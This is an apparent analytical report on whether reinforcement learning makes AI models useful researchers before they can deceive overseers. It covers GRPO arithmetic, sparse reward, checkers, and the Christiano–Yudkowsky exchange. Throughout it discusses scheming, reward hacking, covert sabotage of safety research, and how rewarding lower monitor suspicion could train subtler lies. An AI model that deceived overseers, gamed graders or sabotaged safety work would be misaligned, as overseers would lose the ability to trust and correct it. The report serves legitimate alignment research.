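# Feedback for learning research and feedback for learning deception in trained AI models

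## The claim that training teaches research before deception

Developers train the most capable AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some people infer that, if skill follows reward, models should become useful researchers some time before they become dangerous deceivers. They argue that models get enormous amounts of practice at work resembling research, because a computer can score a proof or a program automatically. They also argue that models seldom succeed in deceiving their supervisors, who penalise the attempts they notice. In the interval, AI could help work out how to make later, stronger AI safe, without yet being able to undermine the effort.

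### How a model learns from reward

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts how passages from a huge quantity of text continue, one small piece at a time. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the same mistake less likely. Because the text contains many examples of programming, mathematics and people lying to each other, the model learns a good deal about all three.

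Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred independent experts, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computation when the model runs. Earlier progress came mostly from bigger models and more data.

Reinforcement learning is part of post-training. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives it a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to repeat behavior that received high rewards. Graders that test the work itself, such as proof checkers and software test suites, are called checkers.

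The process needs little human judgement. In coding tasks, for example, tests can grade a program without anyone reading it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a setup built on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from software projects. The model receives a bug report, such as one saying that a program crashes when someone opens an empty file. It works inside a sealed copy of the project with no internet connection, typing commands, reading the output, editing files and running tests until it submits a fix. The reward then depends only on whether the fix passes the project's own tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a basic grader of this type in under thirty lines of code. It saves the model's program next to the tests, runs them, and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds.

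### Deception, scheming and the difference between can and would

Strategic deception means deliberately causing a false belief to serve a goal. *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for such behaviour, also counts failed attempts. One of its examples is GPT-4 lying to a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to get past a captcha. The paper excludes pathological liars whose lies serve no consistent end, and models that flatter users only because their training data contained a lot of flattery.

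Scheming is narrower than deception. A scheming model covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares this to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks. If he does it well, he looks to outsiders as lawful as an honest trader, and more effective. Scheming requires both secrecy and an unintended goal, which *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, calls covertness and misalignment. A model that openly refuses an instruction may be misaligned, but it is not scheming.

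A model can lie to other people without lying to its developers. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* describes a developer who gives a model a bank account and rewards it whenever the balance goes up. The model might learn to send fraudulent emails that trick strangers into wiring it money. Its lies would be deliberate, but it would not need to hide anything from the developer or even understand its own situation. The hopeful claim about training is instead about deceiving overseers, meaning the people and systems that watch a model for misconduct, both in training and in use.

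The claim is also about ability, which is easy to confuse with disposition. A model might be able to deceive but not inclined to, or inclined to but bad at it. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of simulated workplaces for testing AI agents, measures the two separately. It tests disposition, usually called propensity, by recording whether agents scheme of their own accord, and capability by giving them guidance on how to scheme and recording whether they succeed. Many published figures concern only disposition. For example, when OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason from written rules against covert action, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Those rates don't measure how well either model could have deceived if it had tried, and OpenAI expects stronger models to be better at scheming.

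Ability matters so much to the claim because a limited ability to deceive offers some protection even when a model's disposition is bad. Apollo Research describes a model that has hidden aims but always behaves as intended, because its designers would certainly catch any misstep. Such a model may be safe in practice, though Apollo warns that this arrangement could be fragile.

### The argument in steps

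Written out, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Research-like work earns frequent reward, and checkers can compute that reward.
2. Attempts to deceive overseers seldom earn reward, and overseers punish the attempts they catch.
3. A skill grows with the amount of usable reward it receives.
4. Therefore models become useful at research before their deception becomes dangerous.

The first premise has the most direct support. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical survey, lists domains in which a program can verify an answer: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database behind them, and games. For coding, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that practitioners widely regard passing or failing a test suite as the most reliable reward available, and that automated pipelines can build such tests at scale. Both works add that a wrong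 solution sometimes passes. Fixing a bug is also somewhat different from doing research, since no test suite scores whether a research question is worth asking.

For the second premise, Apollo Research gives a reason to expect that deceiving overseers will be hard. If designers actively look for deception, a model has to game its training and fool the designers' tests at the same time. But Apollo's later *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) argues that overseers will always miss something, and that misbehaviour keeps its full reward when it helps with a task and goes unnoticed. Punishment would delay the ability to deceive only if it made a model less skilled at deception, and it might instead leave the model equally skilled but less willing.

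The third premise relies on the fact that, in reinforcement learning, a model learns almost nothing from a task it almost never gets right. Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. The conclusion also assumes that deception skill comes mainly from rewarded deception, rather than from pretraining or as a by-product of other skills. And it compares two thresholds, "useful" and "dangerous", but the premises contain no information about either.

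### What depends on it

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the hoped-for interval a "sweet spot", in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve how humanity handles AI risk but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. If such a period exists and lasts, developers could hold capabilities roughly where they are and put large amounts of AI labour into alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They could also use AI systems to strengthen computer security or test other models for danger.

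Carlsmith thinks this period might not occur or might go unused. AI might become able to overpower people by the time it can help much, or even earlier. Progress might be so fast that the period passes before anyone uses it. Or developers might fail to get useful work out of models capable of it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, goes further and expects no clear gap in time after AI reaches expert level at autonomous AI research.

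Safety research also requires a stricter condition than Carlsmith's second. One of his main worries is what he calls differential sabotage, in which AI systems that want power do worse work on safety than on everything else. A model far too weak to overpower anyone might still be able to hide a flaw in a safety experiment. So for the interval to be fully useful, models must be unable to corrupt research without being detected, and they could gain that ability well before they are able to take over.

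### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

The ideas behind the claim go back to an exchange in June 2022. That month Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. It starts from the view that a merely harmless AI helps nobody, because some other developer will soon build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must use AI for a "pivotal" act, one large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He offers this as a mild overestimate of the power needed, not as a proposal. He adds that a system able to do it would also be powerful enough to build nanotechnology.

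In point 11 of the list, Yudkowsky argued that a developer cannot afford a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so a system that succeeds must generalize far beyond what it practised in training. He knew of no smaller act that would prevent the next project from destroying the world. He argued that there was no case in which developers could train a safe level of ability through millions of cheap runs in a safe environment and then use that ability to prevent that destruction.

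The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with his own list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), noting that he states most of it without argument. In disagreement 15, he says Yudkowsky has the wrong kind of system in mind. Christiano expects early transformative AI to learn smaller tasks with shorter feedback loops. Developers would then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects, at first with many humans involved, so no single model would have to go straight from practice problems to nanotechnology.

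Christiano's disagreement 7 is that AI will probably become very useful, including for alignment, before it is catastrophically dangerous. He expects models to propose ideas, spot problems with them and suggest repairs, in small ways at first, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double that pace, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He adds that this does not eliminate the problem.

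Neither item mentions how often deception earns reward. Christiano comes closest in disagreement 25, on whether AI will be able to manipulate people by the time it can do pivotal work. For minds with a human-like mix of talents, he thinks superhuman research and superhuman persuasion would arrive at around the same time, and that which comes first "could easily go either way". His reasons to bet on research are that developers would train the systems mainly for it, supply tools designed for it, and have many AIs collaborating on it. He also leans "very weakly" towards AI having a natural advantage in research, because research is so far from what humans evolved to do. This argument is much more tentative than the four-step argument, and it concerns persuasion in general, not only fooling overseers.

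Christiano's reply has held up on the method of training. The coding setups above provide the kind of small tasks with quick automatic feedback that it relies on, and *The Verification Horizon* describes such tasks as a major source of synthetic coding data for large models. The reply is less complete on safety. A commenter under Christiano's post tentatively read point 11 as a dilemma in which a system trained on weak tasks either stays too weak for the pivotal job, or has acquired a general core of intelligence and will kill its makers once they set it to work. Combining many modest abilities answers the concern that the system will be too weak, but it does not show that models good at all those small tasks will lack the general ability that also makes for good deception.

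Other points in Yudkowsky's list also bear on this claim. In point 8, he argues that the best algorithms for solving problems we want solved readily generalize to problems we don't, just as any system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. If research and deception are related in that way, counting the rewards for each separately misses most of what happens in training. Point 21 starts from something close to the first premise. Yudkowsky argues that when a model has a false belief about the world, reality "hits back" and training corrects it, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that merely looks right on the training tasks. He concludes that capabilities will generalize further than good aims. Others see this uneven feedback as a reason to hope that research ability will come before deception, but it makes him pessimistic about what the capable system will want.

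Yet he does not expect deception early. In point 13, he treats a model deceiving its programmers as a problem that appears at the superintelligent level. He complains that other problems will surface even later, when it is too late to learn from them. Christiano answers that researchers can study this sort of deception in advance. So they disagree mainly about whether anything useful enough comes before deception, and less about whether deception comes late.

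### Graders, overseers and the level at which a skill matters

An important distinction in judging the claim is between the grader, which gives reward, and the overseer, who looks for misconduct. In the coding example, the grader is a test suite, and a model can pass it with a worthless fix by exploiting a gap in the tests. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. It is not strategic deception under this report's definition, because a test suite has no beliefs, but the same trick is deception when the grader is a person. Developers guard against reward hacking by technical means. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), an account of training a commercial coding agent, describes adding the tests for some tasks to the sandbox only after the agent has finished, so that the agent never sees them.

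Overseers have different powers from graders. They can read a model's reasoning, compare its behaviour across situations, retrain it or shut it down. Fooling them may require keeping up a deception for months. Models also get less practice at it, since every rollout is graded but relatively few involve a real contest with someone searching for hidden aims. Training could therefore reward fooling graders often and deceiving overseers only rarely, and how far the first prepares a model for the second is an open question. Apollo Research makes a related distinction between gaming an oversight signal for any motive and gaming it to serve a hidden goal. Apollo studies the first partly because it may develop into the second.

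The other distinction is between how fast a skill grows and when it starts to matter. As a made-up example, suppose research skill starts at 0, gains 3 points a month and becomes useful at 60, which takes 20 months. Deception also starts at 0 but gains only 1 point a month. If deception becomes dangerous at 40 points, the claim is right, because research becomes useful 20 months earlier. If deception becomes dangerous at 15 points, it does so after 15 months, five months before research becomes useful, despite growing a third as fast. If the model also starts with 5 points of deception from pretraining, that time drops to 10 months.

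Nobody has such a scale, and the danger level can change even if the model doesn't. Better detection raises it, and Carlsmith notes that AI labour could help widen the sweet spot by improving the precautions. But success at research can also lower the danger level. Apollo Research uses the term "First Automated Researcher" for an AI system that can keep advancing AI without humans who deeply understand the advances, and whose developer runs so many copies that people can no longer meaningfully supervise most of the work. Under those conditions, even a fairly clumsy deceiver might go undetected.

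## How reward turns into skill, and why rare success teaches little

The argument's third premise is that a skill grows with the usable reward it receives. Whether that holds depends on the procedure that turns scores into changes in a model's weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, introduced a common one called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts the weights directly to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Its arithmetic is simple enough that we can work out by hand how much a model can learn from a task it rarely gets right.

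### From a group of attempts to one update

During training, the model attempts a single task, such as fixing a bug, several times. Its output is partly random, so these attempts, called rollouts, differ. A grader gives each rollout a reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward to get that rollout's advantage. Training makes everything the model wrote in a rollout slightly more likely if the advantage is positive, and slightly less likely if it is negative.

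Suppose the model attempts the bug eight times and two of its fixes pass the tests. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25. The original GRPO also divides these by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That is about 0.43 here, so the advantages become roughly 1.73 and −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, while later experiments often use eight.

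An older method, PPO, needed a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of computation. But the model can learn from a group only if its rollouts earn different rewards. If all eight fail, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. The advantages are also 0 if all eight pass.

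The guide *What Broke & Why* describes a training run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Every attempt failed, so the rewards within each group were identical and the model had nothing to learn from, even though there was no bug. The fix was to choose an easier task, raise the difficulty gradually, and check before launch that groups would contain both passes and failures.

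Even when a group contains a success, GRPO gives every word of a rollout the same advantage, including the words in pointless detours. If many rollouts pass, the useful steps recur among them and the detours tend to cancel out. With only one pass, GRPO cannot separate the useful steps from the detours. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) formalises the point that when successes are rare, GRPO estimates what success looks like from very few samples, often one, which makes the update noisy.

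### How the signal fades as success becomes rare

The pass rate, written *p*, is the share of a model's rollouts on a task that earn the reward. When it is very low, the reward is sparse, meaning that most rollouts say nothing about how to improve. For a group of *n* rollouts, the chance of getting at least one pass and at least one failure is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which is what remains after subtracting the chance that all pass and the chance that all fail.

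Information theory gives a second measure. A pass/fail reward carries at most

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits on average, a quantity known as its entropy. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. If a model fails 999 times in 1,000, one more failure is hardly news. Finally, the average wait for a first success is 1/*p* rollouts. For groups of eight, the three measures work out as follows:

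| Pass rate | Groups with both outcomes | Bits per rollout | Average wait for a first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.00 | 2 rollouts |
| 0.3 | 94% | 0.88 | 3.3 rollouts |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.47 | 10 rollouts |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.08 | 100 rollouts |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.011 | 1,000 rollouts |

A model that passes 30% of the time therefore learns something from nearly every group. At a pass rate of 0.1%, it would find one success every 125 groups on average.

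Larger groups help, but slowly. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups of eight are uniform once the pass rate drops below 8.3%. That threshold falls to 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32, but each doubling also doubles the compute needed per group.

A model can also cross the threshold during training. In one experiment, copies of a small coding model got different amounts of practice at imitating worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The copy with the most practice started with the highest pass rate, 18.7%, but ended up worst because its attempts had become too similar. By step 200 of reinforcement learning, its pass rate had fallen to 2%, where the formula implies that 85% of groups are uniform. (That figure assumes all problems are equally hard. If difficulty varies, the true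 share is higher.) In one run, the share of problems it could solve within ten attempts fell from 53% to 18% between steps 50 and 200, then recovered only to 33%. A decent starting pass rate therefore doesn't guarantee improvement, because learning also needs variety among the attempts.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a similar pattern across training checkpoints, where models that fail more problems on every attempt also perform worse overall. This evidence is weaker because a weak model would fail more problems whatever made it weak.

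### When two behaviours compete

Pass rates describe success at a whole task. Deception is usually one way of going about a task, in competition with others, so it helps to have a formula for behaviours. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive one as part of a study of when training teaches models to bluff. Suppose a share *h* of rollouts shows one behaviour and the rest show another. Using the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, the average push a group gives towards the first behaviour is

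(*n* − 1) × *h* × (1 − *h*) × (expected reward of the first − expected reward of the second)

The sign of the push depends only on which behaviour earns more reward, but its size also depends on how evenly the model divides its attempts between them. With eight rollouts and a reward difference of 1, the push is 1.75 when the model tries each behaviour half the time. When it tries the first behaviour once in 1,000 rollouts, the push is 0.007, which is 250 times smaller.

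A rare behaviour can therefore earn a high reward and still spread slowly, though its growth speeds up as it becomes more common. If the reward difference stays fixed and each unit of push has the same effect on the odds of the behaviour, going from 0.1% to 0.2% of rollouts takes about half of the training needed to go from 0.1% to 50%. Anyone tracking only the behaviour's frequency would see almost no change for a long time, then see it quickly become common. Training is just as slow to remove a rare behaviour that gets less reward than the alternative, because most groups don't contain it.

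### How often the opportunity comes up

The amount a model learns also depends on how many groups of each kind it gets. In a hypothetical training run with 100,000 groups of eight, 99,000 are ordinary coding tasks with a pass rate of 30%. In the other 1,000, the model can earn reward only by deceiving an overseer, and it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Coding then produces about 93,300 mixed groups, and deception produces about eight. The coding rewards carry up to 698,000 bits of information and the deception rewards about 91. Numbers like these strongly support the hopeful argument.

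The comparison changes if the model can also deceive during ordinary work. Suppose a human reviewer grades the 99,000 coding tasks, and in 0.1% of rollouts the model misleads the reviewer about what it has done. Suppose these misleading rollouts earn reward 80% of the time, and honest ones 30%. About 790 groups then contain at least one misleading rollout, about a hundred times as many as the eight mixed groups before, and on average each pushes the model towards deception. That is still far fewer than the groups that teach coding. But counting only the tasks explicitly about deception would miss this effect, because it comes from tasks the developer included for a different purpose.

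How much a model learns also depends on the number of rollouts. At a success rate of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 rollouts produces about one success, and a run of 100 million produces about 100,000. The model learns little per rollout when success is rare, but a developer with enough computing power can run a great many.

### Does so little information matter?

Some people take these low bit counts as a sign that reinforcement learning is an inherently weak way to train a model. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares it with pretraining, where a model gets a correct answer for every token, or word-sized piece of text. He estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of training, while a pass/fail reward provides at most one bit for an entire rollout. Rollouts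 at the time ran to more than 10,000 tokens for hard reasoning problems, and Ord guesses more than a million for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. With million-token rollouts, reinforcement learning provides something like a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

Part of the gap comes from how little the model learns from a wrong guess. If there are four equally likely answers, seeing the right one gives the model 2 bits of information. Hearing only whether its own guess was right gives about 0.8 bits on average, because a wrong guess still leaves three candidates. The difference is far larger when a model chooses among thousands of possible words, so it would be impractical to teach a model English from scratch by marking its guesses right or wrong.

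It is less clear how long a model stays in this low-information zone. One version of the argument assumes that every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. Going from one success in 100,000 to one in ten would then take up most of training. But the scaling laws behind this assumption describe how errors shrink as computation grows, and don't directly describe how a tiny pass rate rises.

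Ord warns against reading too much into the figures. They are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Much internet text is also of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant.

People who are more impressed by reinforcement learning argue that most of the information in pretraining is about which word comes next, while the single bit from a reward is about exactly what the developer wants. In their view, a pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs, so a small, well-targeted change can be enough. As evidence, they point out that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides feedback on every token.

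A recent experiment produced large gains from a small amount of reward information. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-built tasks, using about 13,800 rollouts. Even at a generous four bits per rollout, the rewards would fit in seven kilobytes. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects are much longer than anything in the training set, it went from solving one of 20 tasks to solving five.

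Ord explains such successes by arguing that reinforcement learning develops a narrow range of skills deeply, and that the shortage of information results in a lack of breadth. He recalls that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, practice at one game usually interfered with learning another. The results of Mehta and colleagues are some evidence against this, since the gains carried over to new tasks and to software setups absent from training. But all of those tasks were technical computer work, so the results are little evidence of transfer to something as different as deception.

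Both sides accept that reinforcement learning relies on things the model can already do some of the time. Its inefficiency is a good reason to doubt that it could build skilled deception from nothing. But if pretraining has already produced most of the skill, a few kilobytes of reward might be enough to sharpen it, which makes the inefficiency argument less reassuring.

### Ways to raise a low pass rate

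Developers often run into problems that their models almost never solve. The most direct of several remedies is to add easier problems. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small model a maze-like puzzle with ten paths leading out from a centre, each ten steps long. The model had to find the path that reached a given endpoint. It never succeeded, and standard reinforcement learning did not help. Three more sophisticated methods, including one designed to encourage varied attempts, also failed. But when half the training puzzles had only five paths of five steps each, the model learned to solve the larger ones too.

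Easy puzzles worked only if they were the right kind. When the easy puzzles had two paths of five steps, the model learned to check two paths and then commit to an answer. When they had five paths of two steps, it learned to look up the answer in the puzzle's description. Each trick solved the easy half of the training set but failed on the rest, so the reward stalled at about 0.5.

Training on problems of varied difficulty can also act as a curriculum, even if no one designed it as one. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply whole numbers. When they trained it only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When they randomly mixed every length from three to nine digits, it mastered the shorter problems first, then progressed to longer ones.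 When the mix had only three-, six- and nine-digit numbers, it stalled for long stretches, and its accuracy on nine-digit problems stayed at zero.

Their theory explains why progress on short problems helps so much with long ones. In the simplified setting they analyse, the chance of finishing a task is roughly the reliability of each step raised to the power of the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task only about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. By making each step more reliable, practice on short tasks can therefore raise the pass rate on a long task from near zero to a workable level.

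Partial credit is another remedy. Mehta and colleagues rewarded the share of requested features that worked, so a rollout that met 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25 instead of nothing. They set the reward to zero if the change broke anything that had worked before, so that the model wouldn't trade old features for new ones. The scheme suited their model, which often failed narrowly. Before training, its typical failed attempt on one benchmark still passed 86% of the target tests. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes giving a model credit for individual tests during a 100-step warm-up, then requiring it to pass them all. Learning was faster and steadier than with all-or-nothing scoring from the start.

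Partial credit requires a grader that can recognise progress. Two of the methods that failed for Prakash and Buvanesh scored intermediate steps by checking whether attempts continued from those steps succeeded. When none did, the step scores were all zero too. When stronger models continued the attempts, some scores rose above zero, but the model being trained still failed to learn the puzzle.

In competitive games, developers can use self-play, where a model plays against a copy of itself or an opponent of similar strength. The model then wins about half the time, the rate at which a win/loss result carries the most information. The opponent improves along with the model, so the success rate stays in the useful range.

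It also helps to start from a stronger model, because a task that gives one model no signal can be good training material for a somewhat better one. When Huang and colleagues repeated their multiplication experiment with a newer model of 4 billion parameters, it learned from five-digit problems alone, and even from six-digit ones.

Developers can change how much weight training gives to rare successes. Plain reinforcement learning in effect weights every task equally. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies the weight of a task with a low pass rate *p* by about 1/√*p*, while an ideal alternative would multiply it by 1/*p*. At a pass rate of 0.1%, those factors are about 32 and 1,000. The paper's method, MaxRL, approaches the ideal as the number of rollouts grows. On simple mazes, it did better with 4 rollouts per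 maze than one standard method did with 128. So rare successes teach little partly because of how current algorithms weight them. But even with MaxRL, a group of rollouts with no successes produces no update, and with eight rollouts its factor at a 0.1% pass rate is only about 8.

### What a developer would supply for deception

Anyone who wants AI models to do better research has good reason to apply these remedies to research tasks. Hardly anyone would deliberately use them to train models to deceive overseers, but training could include some of them by accident.

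A progression from easy to hard tasks doesn't have to be planned, as the multiplication experiments show. Training already mixes graders that are easy to fool with stricter ones, and a model might learn to fool the easy ones first and then the stricter ones. That would mostly make it better at fooling graders. Whether it would also learn to mislead overseers depends on how large the gaps in difficulty are, and on whether the easy tricks have anything in common with the hard ones. A model that learns to exploit a hole in a test suite may have learned as little about misleading an attentive investigator as the puzzle-solving model learned about long paths from looking up short ones.

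Partial credit for deception is less likely to arise unplanned, since a developer has no reason to reward a lie that an overseer half believes. The main exception would be a developer who subtracts a monitor's suspicion score from the reward, because a less suspicious lie would then receive more reward than a blatant one. Self-play would require training a deceiver against a detector of similar strength. Safety researchers might do this to improve their detectors, but a company training a coding agent has no need to. A method like MaxRL could reinforce deception unintentionally, because a developer would adopt it to help a model learn more from hard research problems, but it would also give more weight to a rare success that came from misleading the grader.

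A stronger starting model is the only remedy for rare success that a developer is certain to supply. Better pretraining and more practice at research may both make a model more reliable at skills that a long deception also requires, such as following a plan and keeping a story consistent. Suppose a deception takes 50 steps, any of which could give it away, and the model handles each one correctly 87% of the time. It succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts. If general training raises that reliability to 91%, which it could do without rewarding any lies, the model succeeds in about 0.9% of attempts, and the share of groups of eight attempts that include a success to learn from rises from under 1% to about 7%.

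## What proofs, tests and experiments can and cannot reward

The hopeful argument's first premise is that research-like work earns frequent reward from checkers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* that it had used GRPO to train a pretrained model on mathematics and programming problems, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. A very simple checker compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. This training raised the model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

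These rewards depended only on the answer, so a model that reached the right number through bad reasoning still got the full reward. The method also needs problems with known answers, which research problems don't have. Proof checkers, test suites and measured experiments can grade work whose outcome nobody knew beforehand, but a pass means something quite different for each of them.

### Proof checkers

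A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step in the proof of a theorem, both written in a formal language, follows from the axioms or from something already proved. This usually takes seconds or minutes on ordinary processors. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote it.

False passes usually happen because the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. They seldom come from the core of the checker, which its designers keep small so that people can inspect it. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation can make a hard theorem trivial or a true one false. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them. The checker also rejects sound arguments that skip a step any mathematician would accept. A bad translation does little harm in training, since proving the wrong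 theorem is still practice at proving theorems, but it matters much more when somebody wants to rely on the result.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a training run that used Lean to check proofs. A large general model split theorems into smaller statements, a smaller model tried to prove each piece, and the assembled proofs became examples to imitate. In each round of the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, which the developers had picked to be difficult but not hopeless. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. The finished model proved 82.4% of a standard set of competition mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, and 88.9% with 8,192. Its predecessor's best result was 63.5%, but that model was far smaller, so the training explains only part of the difference.

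Lean gives no credit for a nearly finished proof. One way around this is to split a theorem into smaller theorems that can each pass or fail separately. Another is to train on variants of the problem. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system, AlphaProof, that did this when it could not solve a problem. It generated many variants, some of them easier, and trained on those before returning to the original. It solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way, including the hardest, spending two to three days on each.

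### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its behavior with the expected behavior. A pass shows that the program behaved correctly in those cases, but not that it would in others. Running the tests takes anywhere from seconds to many minutes. Preparing them is often more work, because a person or an automated pipeline has to build a working copy of the project in which the tests give the same result every time.

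Gaps in a test suite let bad programs through, and overly specific tests reject good ones, for example by requiring an error message with exact wording that wasn't in the bug report. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, the collection of real bugs. They flagged 61% of the tasks for tests that might unfairly fail a valid fix. A model training on such tasks would sometimes score zero for a correct fix.

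Test suites still support effective training. *DeepSWE* (2025), by the Agentica project and Together AI, trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 4,500 software tasks. A fix earned a reward of 1 if it passed the selected tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. After 200 updates, the model's success rate on the reviewed version of SWE-bench had risen about 20 percentage points, to 42.2%. The run took six days on 64 GPUs, or roughly 9,200 GPU-hours.

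Giving credit for each test passed, as Mehta and colleagues did, measures partial progress, but imperfectly. A well-designed program may fail every test because of one bug in a function that the rest of the code uses, while a crude program that handles the common cases passes most of them.

Much of the code researchers write can go through the same process. A test can confirm that a script computes an average correctly, but not that the average answers the researcher's question.

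### Measured experiments

A measured experiment tests a method and produces a number, such as a running time or an error rate. The result shows that the method got this number on this occasion. An improvement of 2% counts as partial progress even if the goal was 50%.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used such a measurement directly as a reward to train a model to write kernels, the small programs that carry out AI's basic calculations on a GPU. An incorrect kernel earned 0, and a correct one earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, so a correct kernel that ran twice as fast earned 2.3. The model could revise its kernel several times, and early versions received some credit for later improvements. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 56% to 82%, and the average speed from about half that of the standard implementation to 10% faster than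 it.

Faster kernels make AI training cheaper, so this work is a real but narrow part of AI research. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a similar problem to compare how much two models help people. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which means they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot on one task, which METR chose because progress on it is easy to measure.

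Experiments are noisier than proofs and usually slower. Timing a kernel takes seconds, but testing a new way to train a model may take hours, and some medical treatments take years to show an effect. Random variation can also make a useless method look good when a researcher tries many methods and keeps the best. Suppose 150 methods are all equally useless, and chance typically moves each measured score by 2 points. The best of them will look about 5 points better than doing nothing.

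### Agents that improve a safety score

AI agents can already do a whole cycle of research with measured results, including in AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten common failings of AI models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each failing, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, pick a method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small open model with that method. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

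Three to five benchmarks measured each failing. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent could not win by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring another. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.

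For all ten failings, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents hadn't been told about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but they were only partial. For flattery, the full system closed 23% of the gap in one run and 29% in another.

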